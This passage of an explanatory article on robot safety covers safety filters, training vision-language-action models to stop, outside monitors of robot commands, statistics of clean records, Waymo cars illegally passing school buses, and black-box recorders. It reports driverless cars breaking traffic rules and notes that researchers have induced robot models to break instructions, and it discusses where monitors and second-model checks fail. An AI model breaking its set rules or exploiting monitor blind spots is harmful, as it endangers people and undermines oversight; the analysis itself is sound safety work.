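The company introduced a benchmark for this arrangement, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the movement model, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models on two further benchmarks, one for following safety instructions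 and one for detecting people nearby. The model also halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear.

None of these results is a failure rate like the one MiR publishes for its personnel detection, because a benchmark score gives only the share of chosen test cases that a model got right. ER 2 was also off by an average of 0.96 seconds on a test of finding the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. That test did not involve detecting people, but a delivery robot that noticed a pedestrian about that late would travel another 77 cm.

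Google DeepMind's caveat that stopping for people is not a safety-rated feature dates from the previous version, Gemini Robotics 1.5. In the model card for the new reasoning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company also tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. A customer who relied only on the model's stopping to protect people near a humanoid would be ignoring that instruction.

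### A filter that can be proved

An engineer who cannot prove anything about the network can still prove something about a safety filter that checks its commands. Many filters use a control barrier condition. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, and the filter limits how fast h can decrease.

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 0.5 m from any person. Let h = d − 0.5 m, where d is the distance between them. The filter limits the closing speed to h times 1 per second. At d = 1.0 m, h is 0.5 m, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the network asks for 0.8 m/s, the filter cuts the command to 0.5 m/s. The filter starts to intervene at 1.3 m, where the limit equals the robot's cruising speed, and allows only 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. The robot therefore slows down gradually, whereas the original 1.0 m rule makes it brake to a standstill.

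If h can never fall faster than h times 1 per second, then after t seconds it is at least its starting value times e⁻ᵗ, which is always above zero. The robot can get closer to the 0.5 m line but never reaches it. This proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds for any movement the network proposes.

The guarantee depends on the robot being able to obey the limit. Following the limit down from 0.8 m/s initially takes a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², which is within the robot's 1.0 m/s² braking capacity. If the engineer had chosen a rate of 2 per second, the filter would not start braking until 0.9 m and would then need 1.6 m/s², so the proof would not apply to this robot. The closing speed also includes the other person's movement. If someone 1.0 m away is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot would have to reverse at 1.1 m/s to satisfy the condition. If a pedestrian steps out 0.25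 m ahead, h is negative from the start and the guarantee does not apply.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested a filter of this type on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. They enclosed the gripper and each object in its own ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Twenty times a second, the filter looked for the smallest change to the model's command that would satisfy the condition for every obstacle. If it found no such change, it stopped the arm.

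In one group of tasks with moving obstacles, the unfiltered arm hit something in 84.5 per cent of episodes. A filter modelled on AEGIS, the safety layer in *VLSA*, located the obstacle only once, at the start, and reduced this to 62.0 per cent. The full filter, which updated the positions at every step, reduced it to 29.0 per cent. With the full filter, the arm completed its task in 66.5 per cent of episodes, down from 86.5, but it did so without any collision in 54.5 per cent, up from 14.5.

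The remaining collisions have several causes. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit things, and it doesn't correct errors in locating objects. The formula also simplifies the geometry, which is why Park and colleagues call it a practical margin and not a formal certificate of safety. The filter also partly depends on the model. An arm has to touch the object it is meant to pick up, so the filter uses the network's internal signals to identify which object the arm is reaching for and stops treating that object as an obstacle, even if the network has chosen the wrong one.

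A filter can enforce limits on quantities that the robot measures or estimates well, such as distance, speed and, with a good model of contact, force. It cannot determine whether an object is dangerous to a particular person. Kim and colleagues give the example of handing someone a knife, and the ASIMOV paper mentions serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. A robot could hold out the peanuts at a safe speed and distance. To forbid that with a filter, an engineer would need a formula for h that depends on what the object is and who is receiving it, and only a learned model could supply those values.

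### Training a model to stop

Engineers can also try to train the prohibition into the model. Testing whether they have succeeded is hard because most benchmarks focus on narrow questions, such as whether a model accepts or refuses a request. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that this is not enough to assess how a robot responds to risk. For example, a robot may be halfway through a task when the task becomes forbidden.

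In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary model begin a prohibited task in simulation, then handed control to a model trained not to do it. Some of the retrained models never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, yet turned it on in every episode when they took over midway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

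To fix this, the team replaced the correct movements in recordings of the prohibited task with a command to stay still and keep the gripper as it was, then retrained the model on these alongside normal recordings of permitted tasks. After a takeover, the original model completed the prohibited task in 99.7 per cent of episodes and the retrained one in 1.3 per cent, with no recorded drops or falls. The retrained model still succeeded at 96.9 and 93.1 per cent of permitted tasks in two of the test suites, slightly fewer than before. When the team left the permitted tasks out of the training, the model stopped reliably but could no longer do anything else.

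Zero drops is a good but limited result. Each of those two suites had 320 episodes, 40 for each combination of four prohibited tasks and two takeover points. A model that dropped things in just under 1 per cent of episodes would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 320 without a drop. The team also chose only tasks where holding still is an appropriate response, which it would not be for a robot carrying something unstable. The experiments used one type of model, trained once, and no physical robot.

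*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a robot model for general caution instead of against particular tasks. Earlier methods such as SafeVLA subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward for completing the task, so the model can trade safety against task completion. ShieldVLA separates the two by training a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. If it can, training rewards only progress on the task, and if it can't, only getting back to safety. An image-and-text model supplies the safety scores by rating each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

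Across five simulated environments, ShieldVLA's success rate was on average 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's, where success meant reaching the goal without any violation. Tayal and Nambi report that safety cost, a running total of violations, fell by an average of 57 per cent, but their results for the separate environments average about 47 per cent. On a reaching task with a robot arm, the cost was 45.0 with no safety training, 13.4 with SafeVLA and 3.5 with ShieldVLA, and 45 per cent of ShieldVLA's episodes succeeded. No filter catches the remaining violations while the robot is running.

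### Watching the movements from outside

A monitor can watch a learned model's commands without access to its parameters. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, ran three types of learned controller through 450 simulated episodes to find which warning signs were associated with failure. Gupta scored each sign by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode shows more of the sign than a randomly chosen successful one, so a score of 0.5 is equivalent to chance.

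Frequent reversals of direction were the best sign of failure, with values from 0.79 to 0.93. Exceeding a speed limit, a common check in robot software, scored only 0.41 to 0.69. For one controller, episodes with more speeding were slightly more likely to succeed, because successful movements were larger. Speed limits are still useful, since a slower robot does less damage when it hits something, but a clean speed record is poor evidence that the robot did the right thing.

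The study measured task failure, but a robot can complete its task while breaking a prohibition. Gupta also calculated the signs over whole episodes, so the results do not show how early a monitor could raise the alarm. More fundamentally, a monitor that receives only the commands cannot detect a smooth, normal-looking movement towards the wrong object. It would also need the camera images and the instruction.

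### Separate guardrails or safety training

Researchers have induced robots' AI models to break their instructions, which is one reason to put a safeguard outside the model. Kim and colleagues argue more broadly that training improves typical behaviour but creates no barrier between a bad decision and the motors, so nothing stops the robot if the model makes a bad decision in a situation unlike its training. They argue that a separate component can stop the robot, and that engineers can verify and update that component independently of the model. The control barrier proof supports their argument because it holds for any network.

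The argument for training is that filters can enforce only the prohibitions an engineer can express as a measurable quantity, and many that people care about can't be expressed that way. A filter may also make the robot less useful, as it did in the moving-obstacle test, whereas ShieldVLA improved both safety and task success. Kim's team accepts that no single mechanism is enough and proposes two gates, one that checks whether the model's plans make sense in context and another that enforces physical limits on its commands. They argue for this design in a position paper but do not test it.

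The physical gate is easier to trust than the gate for plans, which would probably be another learned model with the same obstacles to proof. Sermanet and colleagues tested a similar check on seven driving situations where a robot's main model had already issued a dangerous command, such as ignoring a stop sign. A second model, which compared the commands with the images, caught five of the seven when given no constitution and all seven when given the best one. Seven cases are too few to establish an error rate, and the researchers assumed that nobody had tampered with the second model.

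How much a second model adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each model missed 12.3 per cent of dangerous instructions and their errors were unrelated, about 1.5 per cent would get past both. Models trained on similar data probably share some blind spots, which would put the share missed by both between 1.5 and 12.3 per cent. A maker would have to measure that share, and could then claim only that its robot rarely hands anyone something dangerous, not that it never does.

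## What does observed conduct show about a built-in rule?

Makers who cannot prove that a prohibition holds often cite the robot's record instead, for example that it has met thousands of people and never hit one. A clean record is evidence, and we can calculate its strength with basic probability.

### The arithmetic of "it has never happened"

Suppose a robot breaks its rule in a fraction p of the encounters that test it. One encounter passes without a violation with probability 1 − p. If the encounters are independent, n of them in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a rate is implausible if it would produce so clean a record less than 5 per cent of the time, so the highest plausible rate solves

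(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a maker needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a robot breaks its rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters.

A delivery robot that passes 200 people a day would reach those 3,000 encounters in 15 days. That record is still compatible with a violation rate just under 1 in 1,000, which would mean a violation roughly every five days. To lower the bound to one in a million, the same robot would have to run for about 41 years without a violation. No finite record brings the bound to zero, so conduct alone cannot establish that a robot will never break the rule.

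If the 3,000 encounters include a single breach, the upper bound rises from 1.0 to about 1.6 per 1,000, and the maker needs about 4,700 encounters in total, with no second breach, to bring it back to 1.0.

Only encounters that test the rule count as trials in the formula. Starship said its robots had passed the Tallinn junction more than 4,000 times before one of them drove into the path of a bus. If none of those passes had involved a violation and all counted as trials, the rule of three would put the violation rate below about 1 in 1,300. But a pass on green doesn't show how a robot behaves on red. If half the robots arrived on red, there were about 2,000 trials. If one in twenty of those took place after dark with the billboard lit, there were about 100 trials under the conditions of the crash, and the upper bound on the violation rate in those conditions is about 3 in 100.

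Someone also has to notice the violations. If observers catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The assumption that encounters are independent is the one whose failure is easiest to miss. Suppose a robot has 3,000 clean encounters with school buses at 30 bus stops, 100 at each, and that it fails only where a bend in the road hides the bus's lights. Repeat encounters at the same stop add almost no information, so the record amounts to 30 trials, and the robot could still fail every time at nearly one bus stop in ten.

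Finally, p has to stay the same. A software update, a new city, a new season or a new type of bus can change it, so strictly the count starts again from zero each time. A maker can argue that an update to the battery software leaves the braking behaviour alone and that the old record still applies, but that argument has to rest on knowledge of how the parts of the software affect each other, because the count doesn't show this.

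### Miles as evidence

The best-known use of this arithmetic is a 2016 estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have taken about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

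That looked out of reach at the time. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued when it opened an investigation of the company. If that pace merely held, the total was about 240 million miles by the start of December 2026.

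Waymo changed its software many times while driving those miles, so they do not all test the same version. Phil Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for some 30 years, objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company drove most of its miles on versions other than the current one. A mileage total also averages over every kind of driving, so a car can have an excellent record overall and a poor one in a rare situation, such as meeting a school bus.

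### Cars that were meant to stop

American school buses carry flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. Every state forbids drivers to pass a bus whose arm is extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, past the arm that keeps children from walking close to the bumper, and drove away down the bus's left side, past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. The agency considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, given how many miles Waymo's cars were driving.

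Waymo said in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* that the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and the stop sign were not visible, and that it had kept a safe distance from the children. If so, the rule about flashing lights may have been intact but not triggered, as when the delivery robot's cameras miss a pedestrian. A careful human driver who saw a school bus from the side with children climbing out would probably have inferred that the lights were flashing, but a rule triggered only by visible lights does not include that inference.

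There was much more footage in Austin, Texas. The school district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the cameras send clips of suspected violations to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard the doubtful ones. The district's police then review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner.

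By 20 November 2025 the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a school bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. In a letter from Austin ISD (2025), the district's lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee its cars would obey the law. Four days later Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo by email whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

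### A rule that gave way to another rule

Waymo explained the cause in the report it filed with the regulator on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. None had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owns them all and had already changed their software remotely.

The cars did have a rule about stopping for school buses. They also had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The two were usually compatible. But a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was now blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

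Both pieces of software had been in the cars for some time without producing this result. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the cars began to classify themselves as obstructions during encounters with school buses. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first violation that Waymo traced to it happened on 22 September.

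This is a clear example of an update invalidating earlier evidence. According to Waymo, its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July without this fault, but a fleet running the new release produced it within about a week. Engineers had changed a prediction component, not the school bus rule itself. Another feature used that component's output to decide whether to override the rule.

The requirement did not say whether "stop for a school bus with flashing lights" or "do not obstruct priority vehicles" takes precedence when both apply, and the software resolved the conflict incorrectly. The automatic consistency check that found conflicts in the dressing robot's requirements looks for this kind of problem, but it needs both rules written formally. Waymo's remedy was to rank staying stopped for a bus with active signals above getting out of a vehicle's way.

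According to Waymo's recall report, the company's engineers found the behaviour in October while looking into a rise in the rate at which cars passed school buses. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it across the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo reported knowing of 12 citations related to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

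Waymo told the school district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place, and the district complained that five of the 19 violations came after that letter. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because installation took until 17 November and some of the cars may still have been running the old release.

The number of citations is harder to reconcile with Waymo's explanation. If the company tied only 12 to the fault, at least seven of Austin's 19 violations had another cause, or Waymo had not yet classified them. The recall describes cars that stop, or begin to, and then set off too early. Koopman argues that this does not match the videos, because in many of them the car never visibly slowed. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all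 before reaching it. A car that never slows has probably failed earlier, at recognising the bus or its signals, and ranking one rule above another would not fix that.

### After 17 November

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that updates completed by 17 November had made performance around school buses "better than human drivers". Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* reported that another violation occurred on 1 December. FOX 7 Austin lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24.

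These five violations came after the fix had reached every car, so they show that the fleet still broke the rule. The counts give only a rough idea of whether the fix helped. If holidays took up three of the eight weeks between 17 November and 12 January, the old rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced about seven or eight in the five remaining weeks. The cameras recorded five, but even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer. Waymo's statement that it had seen "material improvement" may have been true, but nobody could have confirmed it from the Austin figures in January.

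In early December the district had also offered its buses and a car park for tests. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and the session lasted four hours. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed it. Waymo described the session as joint data collection on light patterns and conditions. It could not have settled much as a test. Even if each car had approached a bus every two minutes and never made a mistake, the resulting 240 clean trials would only have put an upper bound of about 1 in 80 on the failure rate. The car park also lacked the traffic, side streets and other buses that, according to the recall report, confused the cars.

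### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The violation of 12 January 2026 had yet another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The road has two lanes in each direction and no central barrier. The bus's red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three ordinary cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

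While it waited, the Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which distant humans advise self-driving vehicles: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human-driven car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

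The car did what the law requires until it received the reply. Its software had evidently detected enough to stop the car but not enough to determine whether the rule applied. Based on the preliminary findings, the rule seems to have worked as written, because the car stayed still while its software was uncertain and moved once it received the incorrect answer that the rule did not apply.

The arrangement let a human lift the prohibition, and one mistaken "No" was enough to do it. A stricter design could have required a second agent to agree before a car passed anything that might be a school bus, or could have let an agent confirm the signals but never dismiss them. Either choice would leave more cars standing behind parked buses for no reason, a drawback Waymo would have to weigh. The NTSB's account leaves open what the agent could see on the screen, and whether the other cars driving past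 made "No" look more plausible.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the others in Austin, which include one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. But the prompt and the reply suggest that the recall could have fixed the fault it described without preventing this violation. The recall dealt with a car that overrode its own stop to clear the road, whereas this car drove on because a person told it that there was nothing to stop for.

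### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed, but it can lead to a demand for a further recall.

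The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. Without that total, "a majority" is hard to interpret. The faulty release had been on most of the cars for about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If the weekly rate fell to a quarter of its old level, slightly more than half of the incidents would still have happened after the fix, leaving out ten weeks of summer holidays and assuming NHTSA's count ran up to the autumn. The regulator's statement is therefore compatible with a fix that removed most of the violations, but not with one that removed all of them.

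Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The rule of three applies here too, with weeks in place of encounters. There were about 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November. With no citations in that time, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.15 a week, a tenth of what Austin's cameras were recording in the autumn of 2025. If Waymo's statement is complete, it is good evidence that something changed.

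The claim still depends on conditions that an outsider cannot check. Waymo's cars must be meeting Austin's buses about as often as before, and the cameras and police reviewers must be working as they did. The claim also covers only citations, and a city whose buses have no cameras issues few of them however the cars behave. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions six violations recorded by Atlanta's public schools in addition to Austin's 19, and Koopman suspects many more in places without automatic enforcement. The claim doesn't show which of Waymo's changes made the difference, or whether the next release will preserve it.

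On 20 November 2026, while the query was still open, Waymo announced two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. As in Atlanta, the car was responding to a signal that it could not keep in view.

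The other recall concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving in them. Waymo had already recalled its software over construction zones in June. According to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the company began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. It is not yet public whether the June and November faults share a cause. The nine days between the first updates and the return to freeways would have given the cars few chances to meet an unusual lane closure, and so would have provided little statistical evidence that the fix worked.

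### Better than human drivers?

Waymo defends its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. It says its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, and its safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall. The Austin figures seem to support this defence. The district's police had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses, and Waymo's 24 were about a third of one per cent of them. On East Oltorf Street, five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them without stopping or while the Waymo car was still waiting.

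Koopman replies that there are far more people than robotaxis. He puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars, so 24 violations are 12 per 100 cars, and he estimates that about 1 in 100 of the area's private cars received a citation. The comparison is rough, as he acknowledges. Its main weakness is that a taxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car does. If a Waymo car met twelve times as many stopped school buses as the average private car, the two rates per bus encountered would be equal.

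The crash figure does not settle the dispute either, because it covers all driving and the dispute is about one situation. Koopman's standard is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in each specific situation, so a good average elsewhere does not offset a failure at a school bus. Waymo could fairly answer that the average determines how many people get hurt, but an average cannot show that a maker has kept a promise that its robot will not do a particular thing.

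The proper denominator for a violation rate is the number of times each car encountered a stopped school bus. In its information request of 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for this number for each vehicle. Neither Waymo's public comparisons nor Koopman's estimate uses it. With it, anyone could calculate violations per encounter, compare that rate with the rate for human drivers at the same stops, and apply the arithmetic for clean records to each software release separately.

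Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said that about 98 per cent of those who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. Unlike Austin's human drivers, Waymo's cars all run the same software, so in effect the 24 citations went to one driver. A correction should therefore work in every car at once, which is an advantage of software over people. This makes the violations after November more telling than the same number spread over 24 unrelated drivers.

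### What the bus cameras could not record

Waymo's own monitoring caught the first event that the company later traced to the August release, and its engineers had noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often. But the company did not describe the fault publicly until December. By then the Austin district had a dated video of each violation, from cameras it had bought to catch human drivers, and could check the company's assurances against the videos. Without them, little would have contradicted Waymo's statement that the problem had ended on 17 November.

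The cameras recorded what the cars did but not why. A car might stop beside a school bus and then drive on because its rule treats the bus as a stop sign, because the priority-vehicle feature overrode a rule to stay put, because the car failed to detect that the lights were still flashing, or because remote assistance in Michigan gave it a wrong answer. From the bus, the car in the 12 January incident would have looked just like the cars described in the recall. NHTSA's December request therefore asked Waymo for more than footage of the road. It covered video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, recordings of any remote assistance, the exact software version, and a synchronised reconstruction showing the car's planned path, its predictions of how everyone nearby would move, and its speed. NHTSA also asked for an explanation of each decision.

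## What does a robot's recorder need to store?

Waymo could give NHTSA the data it requested only if the cars had recorded it. A robot's maker decides before any accident what the robot stores, how often, and for how long.

An investigator needs to establish what the robot sensed, what its software concluded, what it commanded the motors to do, what its body did, who was controlling it, and which software and settings it was running. Suppose the delivery robot hits a pedestrian. If the laser scanner registered her but the software's list of people omits her, the perception software failed. If the list shows her 0.9 m away and no stop command followed, the planner failed. If the planner commanded a stop and the wheels kept turning, the brakes probably failed. A record of wheel speed alone would look much the same in all three cases.

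*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed at home while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders around the room. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong, and the manufacturer might not be able to find out.

### The ethical black box

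*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, to continuously store the robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states. Winfield and his colleagues call it ethical because they consider it irresponsible to put a robot among people without one, not because it records anything specifically ethical.

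Winfield wrote an early version for the e-puck, a small research robot. The recorder logs two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a code for the robot's current decision, according to Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). The code could include a detail and a reason, such as a left turn of 40 degrees to avoid an obstacle on the right. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. The team built another version for the MIRO robot.

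Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned this experience into draft 0.1 of an open standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder stores one "meta data" record, which identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, and one "data data" record, which gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records of the robot's operation, and when the memory is full, new ones overwrite the oldest. Each record has a time stamp and a checksum, a number computed from the contents that exposes accidental corruption, though deliberate tampering is harder to detect.

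The robot data fields match the investigator's list fairly well. Separate fields record the position the software commanded for each motor and the position the motor reached, so an investigator can tell a bad command from a bad response. Other fields hold sensor readings, camera stills, sound clips, typed or spoken commands, and the decision code with its reason.

But the draft makes almost all of these fields optional. A robot data record must contain the time and some bookkeeping, but it doesn't need to contain any sensor reading, command or decision. The draft has no field for who was in control, although a maker could define one. The robot's version number is also optional, and because there is only one meta data record, an investigator could not tell from it which software version was running when the robot made an older entry.

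The suggested recording rates are also low. The default is one record every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors, and one every ten seconds for camera images. The delivery robot travels 1.6 m in two seconds and needs only 0.8 seconds to brake to a standstill, so a whole emergency stop has a 60 per cent chance of falling between two records. The robot would travel 8 m between camera images.

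### Three staged accidents

The RoboTIPS project, which Jirotka leads, tested the recorder by staging accidents with volunteers and asking investigators, who did not know the script, to work out what had happened. The first was the care-robot scenario, which used a humanoid robot called Pepper. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022), a blog page, reports that two investigators in the April 2022 pilot run correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident from the recorder and from witnesses who were not always reliable. RoboTIPS (2025) reports the same success for a full run in July 2022 with different investigators. In June 2023 the project staged only the investigation of a second case, in which a software virus had changed the behaviour of a girl's toy robot dog. The investigators found the cause.

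The third case is the most informative because part of the recording failed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker wearing powered arm supports that amplify his strength. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, who falls. Later, the worker is hurt when a box drops on him while he is working alone. The recorder stored 12 values once a second, covering muscle signals, the resulting decisions, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

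A fault kept the muscle-sensor data out of the record on the day of the scuffle. The investigators saw no arm movement during it in the remaining data, which suggested that the worker had not pushed his supervisor, but without the muscle signals they had little confidence in this. The readings were also a second apart, so a quick shove could have begun and ended between two of them.

The team was highly confident about the second accident. Every value dropped to zero as the worker fell, and the team correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it. But a recorder fault could also have produced zeros, so the team recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry meaning that the robot is switched on and working.

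The investigators also struggled to interpret the muscle and control data, and asked for a tool to plot or replay it. They wished they had examined the data before interviewing the witnesses, but warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. These exercises show that people can use such a recorder to solve a staged case, but not how much it helps, because no second team tried the same cases without it.

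### Later drafts and adoption

The 2022 draft covered only the data and its format, and Winfield promised to extend it. The project's list of *publications and useful links*, which runs to 2025, includes no later draft. Winfield's blog posts up to *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI* (2025) don't announce one either, and they don't name a manufacturer that has adopted the standard for its products.

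Some of the idea survives in a broader standard, IEEE 7001-2021, from the engineering association IEEE. Its most prominent requirement for accident investigators is that an autonomous system must have an event data recorder, but according to *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft, the draft specifies the recorder's functions only in very general terms. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, reports a proposal to rely on insurers, courts and customers, who all want the data, to push companies into fitting recorders.

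China has started by giving every humanoid robot a permanent 29-character code, under a standard reported by Zhou (2026) in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*. By June 2026 a national platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the responsible standards committee, argued that without a real-time, trustworthy chain of data it is hard to tell whether a user's mistake or a defect caused an accident. The code identifies the robot involved, but another record is needed to establish what the robot did. The code also helps establish the robot's configuration, because a repairer who replaces a key part must link the code again and retest the machine.

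### Aircraft and car recorders

Flight data recorders date from 1958, and on modern aircraft they store more than 1,000 quantities, including the positions of the control surfaces, the pilots' control movements and the autopilot settings. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues note in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that the recorders take key readings several times a second, and that a separate cockpit voice recorder keeps the pilots' conversation. That conversation can reveal what the crew believed was happening, which control readings don't show.

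A car's event data recorder saves only a few seconds of data around a crash, typically the car's speed, the driver's braking and the state of the airbags. This design was reasonable when the driver made all the decisions. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* points out that when driverless cars carried these recorders, the data showed what went wrong but not why. IEEE 1616.1, a 2023 standard, expands the set of data recorded for automated vehicles, according to IEEE Spectrum.

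| What investigators ask | Aircraft recorders | Traditional car recorder | Ethical black box, draft 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it sense? | Flight conditions and system states | The car's own motion, not its surroundings | Optional sensor readings and images |
| What did it conclude? | Partly, from crew conversation and autopilot settings | No | Optional decision code and reason |
| What did it command? | Control inputs | Driver's pedals | Optional motor demands |
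| What did the body do? | Yes | Yes, for a few seconds | Optional motor positions |
| Who was in control? | Largely, from autopilot settings and voices | Assumes a driver | No dedicated field |
| Which software and settings? | Settings, such as selected speed | Little or nothing | Optional robot version |

Knowing who was in control has become more important since 2022. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* reports that NEO, a household humanoid from 1X Technologies, works on its own only 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and that a person in California wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it for the rest. A recorder for such a robot needs to mark every handover and store the operator's commands. It should also store the pictures as they reached the operator, because a delayed or blurred picture may explain a mistake. The same applies to remote advice, such as the mistaken "No" in Austin.

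### Why recorders keep short windows

Suppose a humanoid robot has 30 joints and records four signals from each (the commanded position, actual position, speed and torque, for example). If each value takes 4 bytes and the robot records 1,000 times a second, the joints produce

30 × 4 × 4 bytes × 1,000 = 0.48 MB per second

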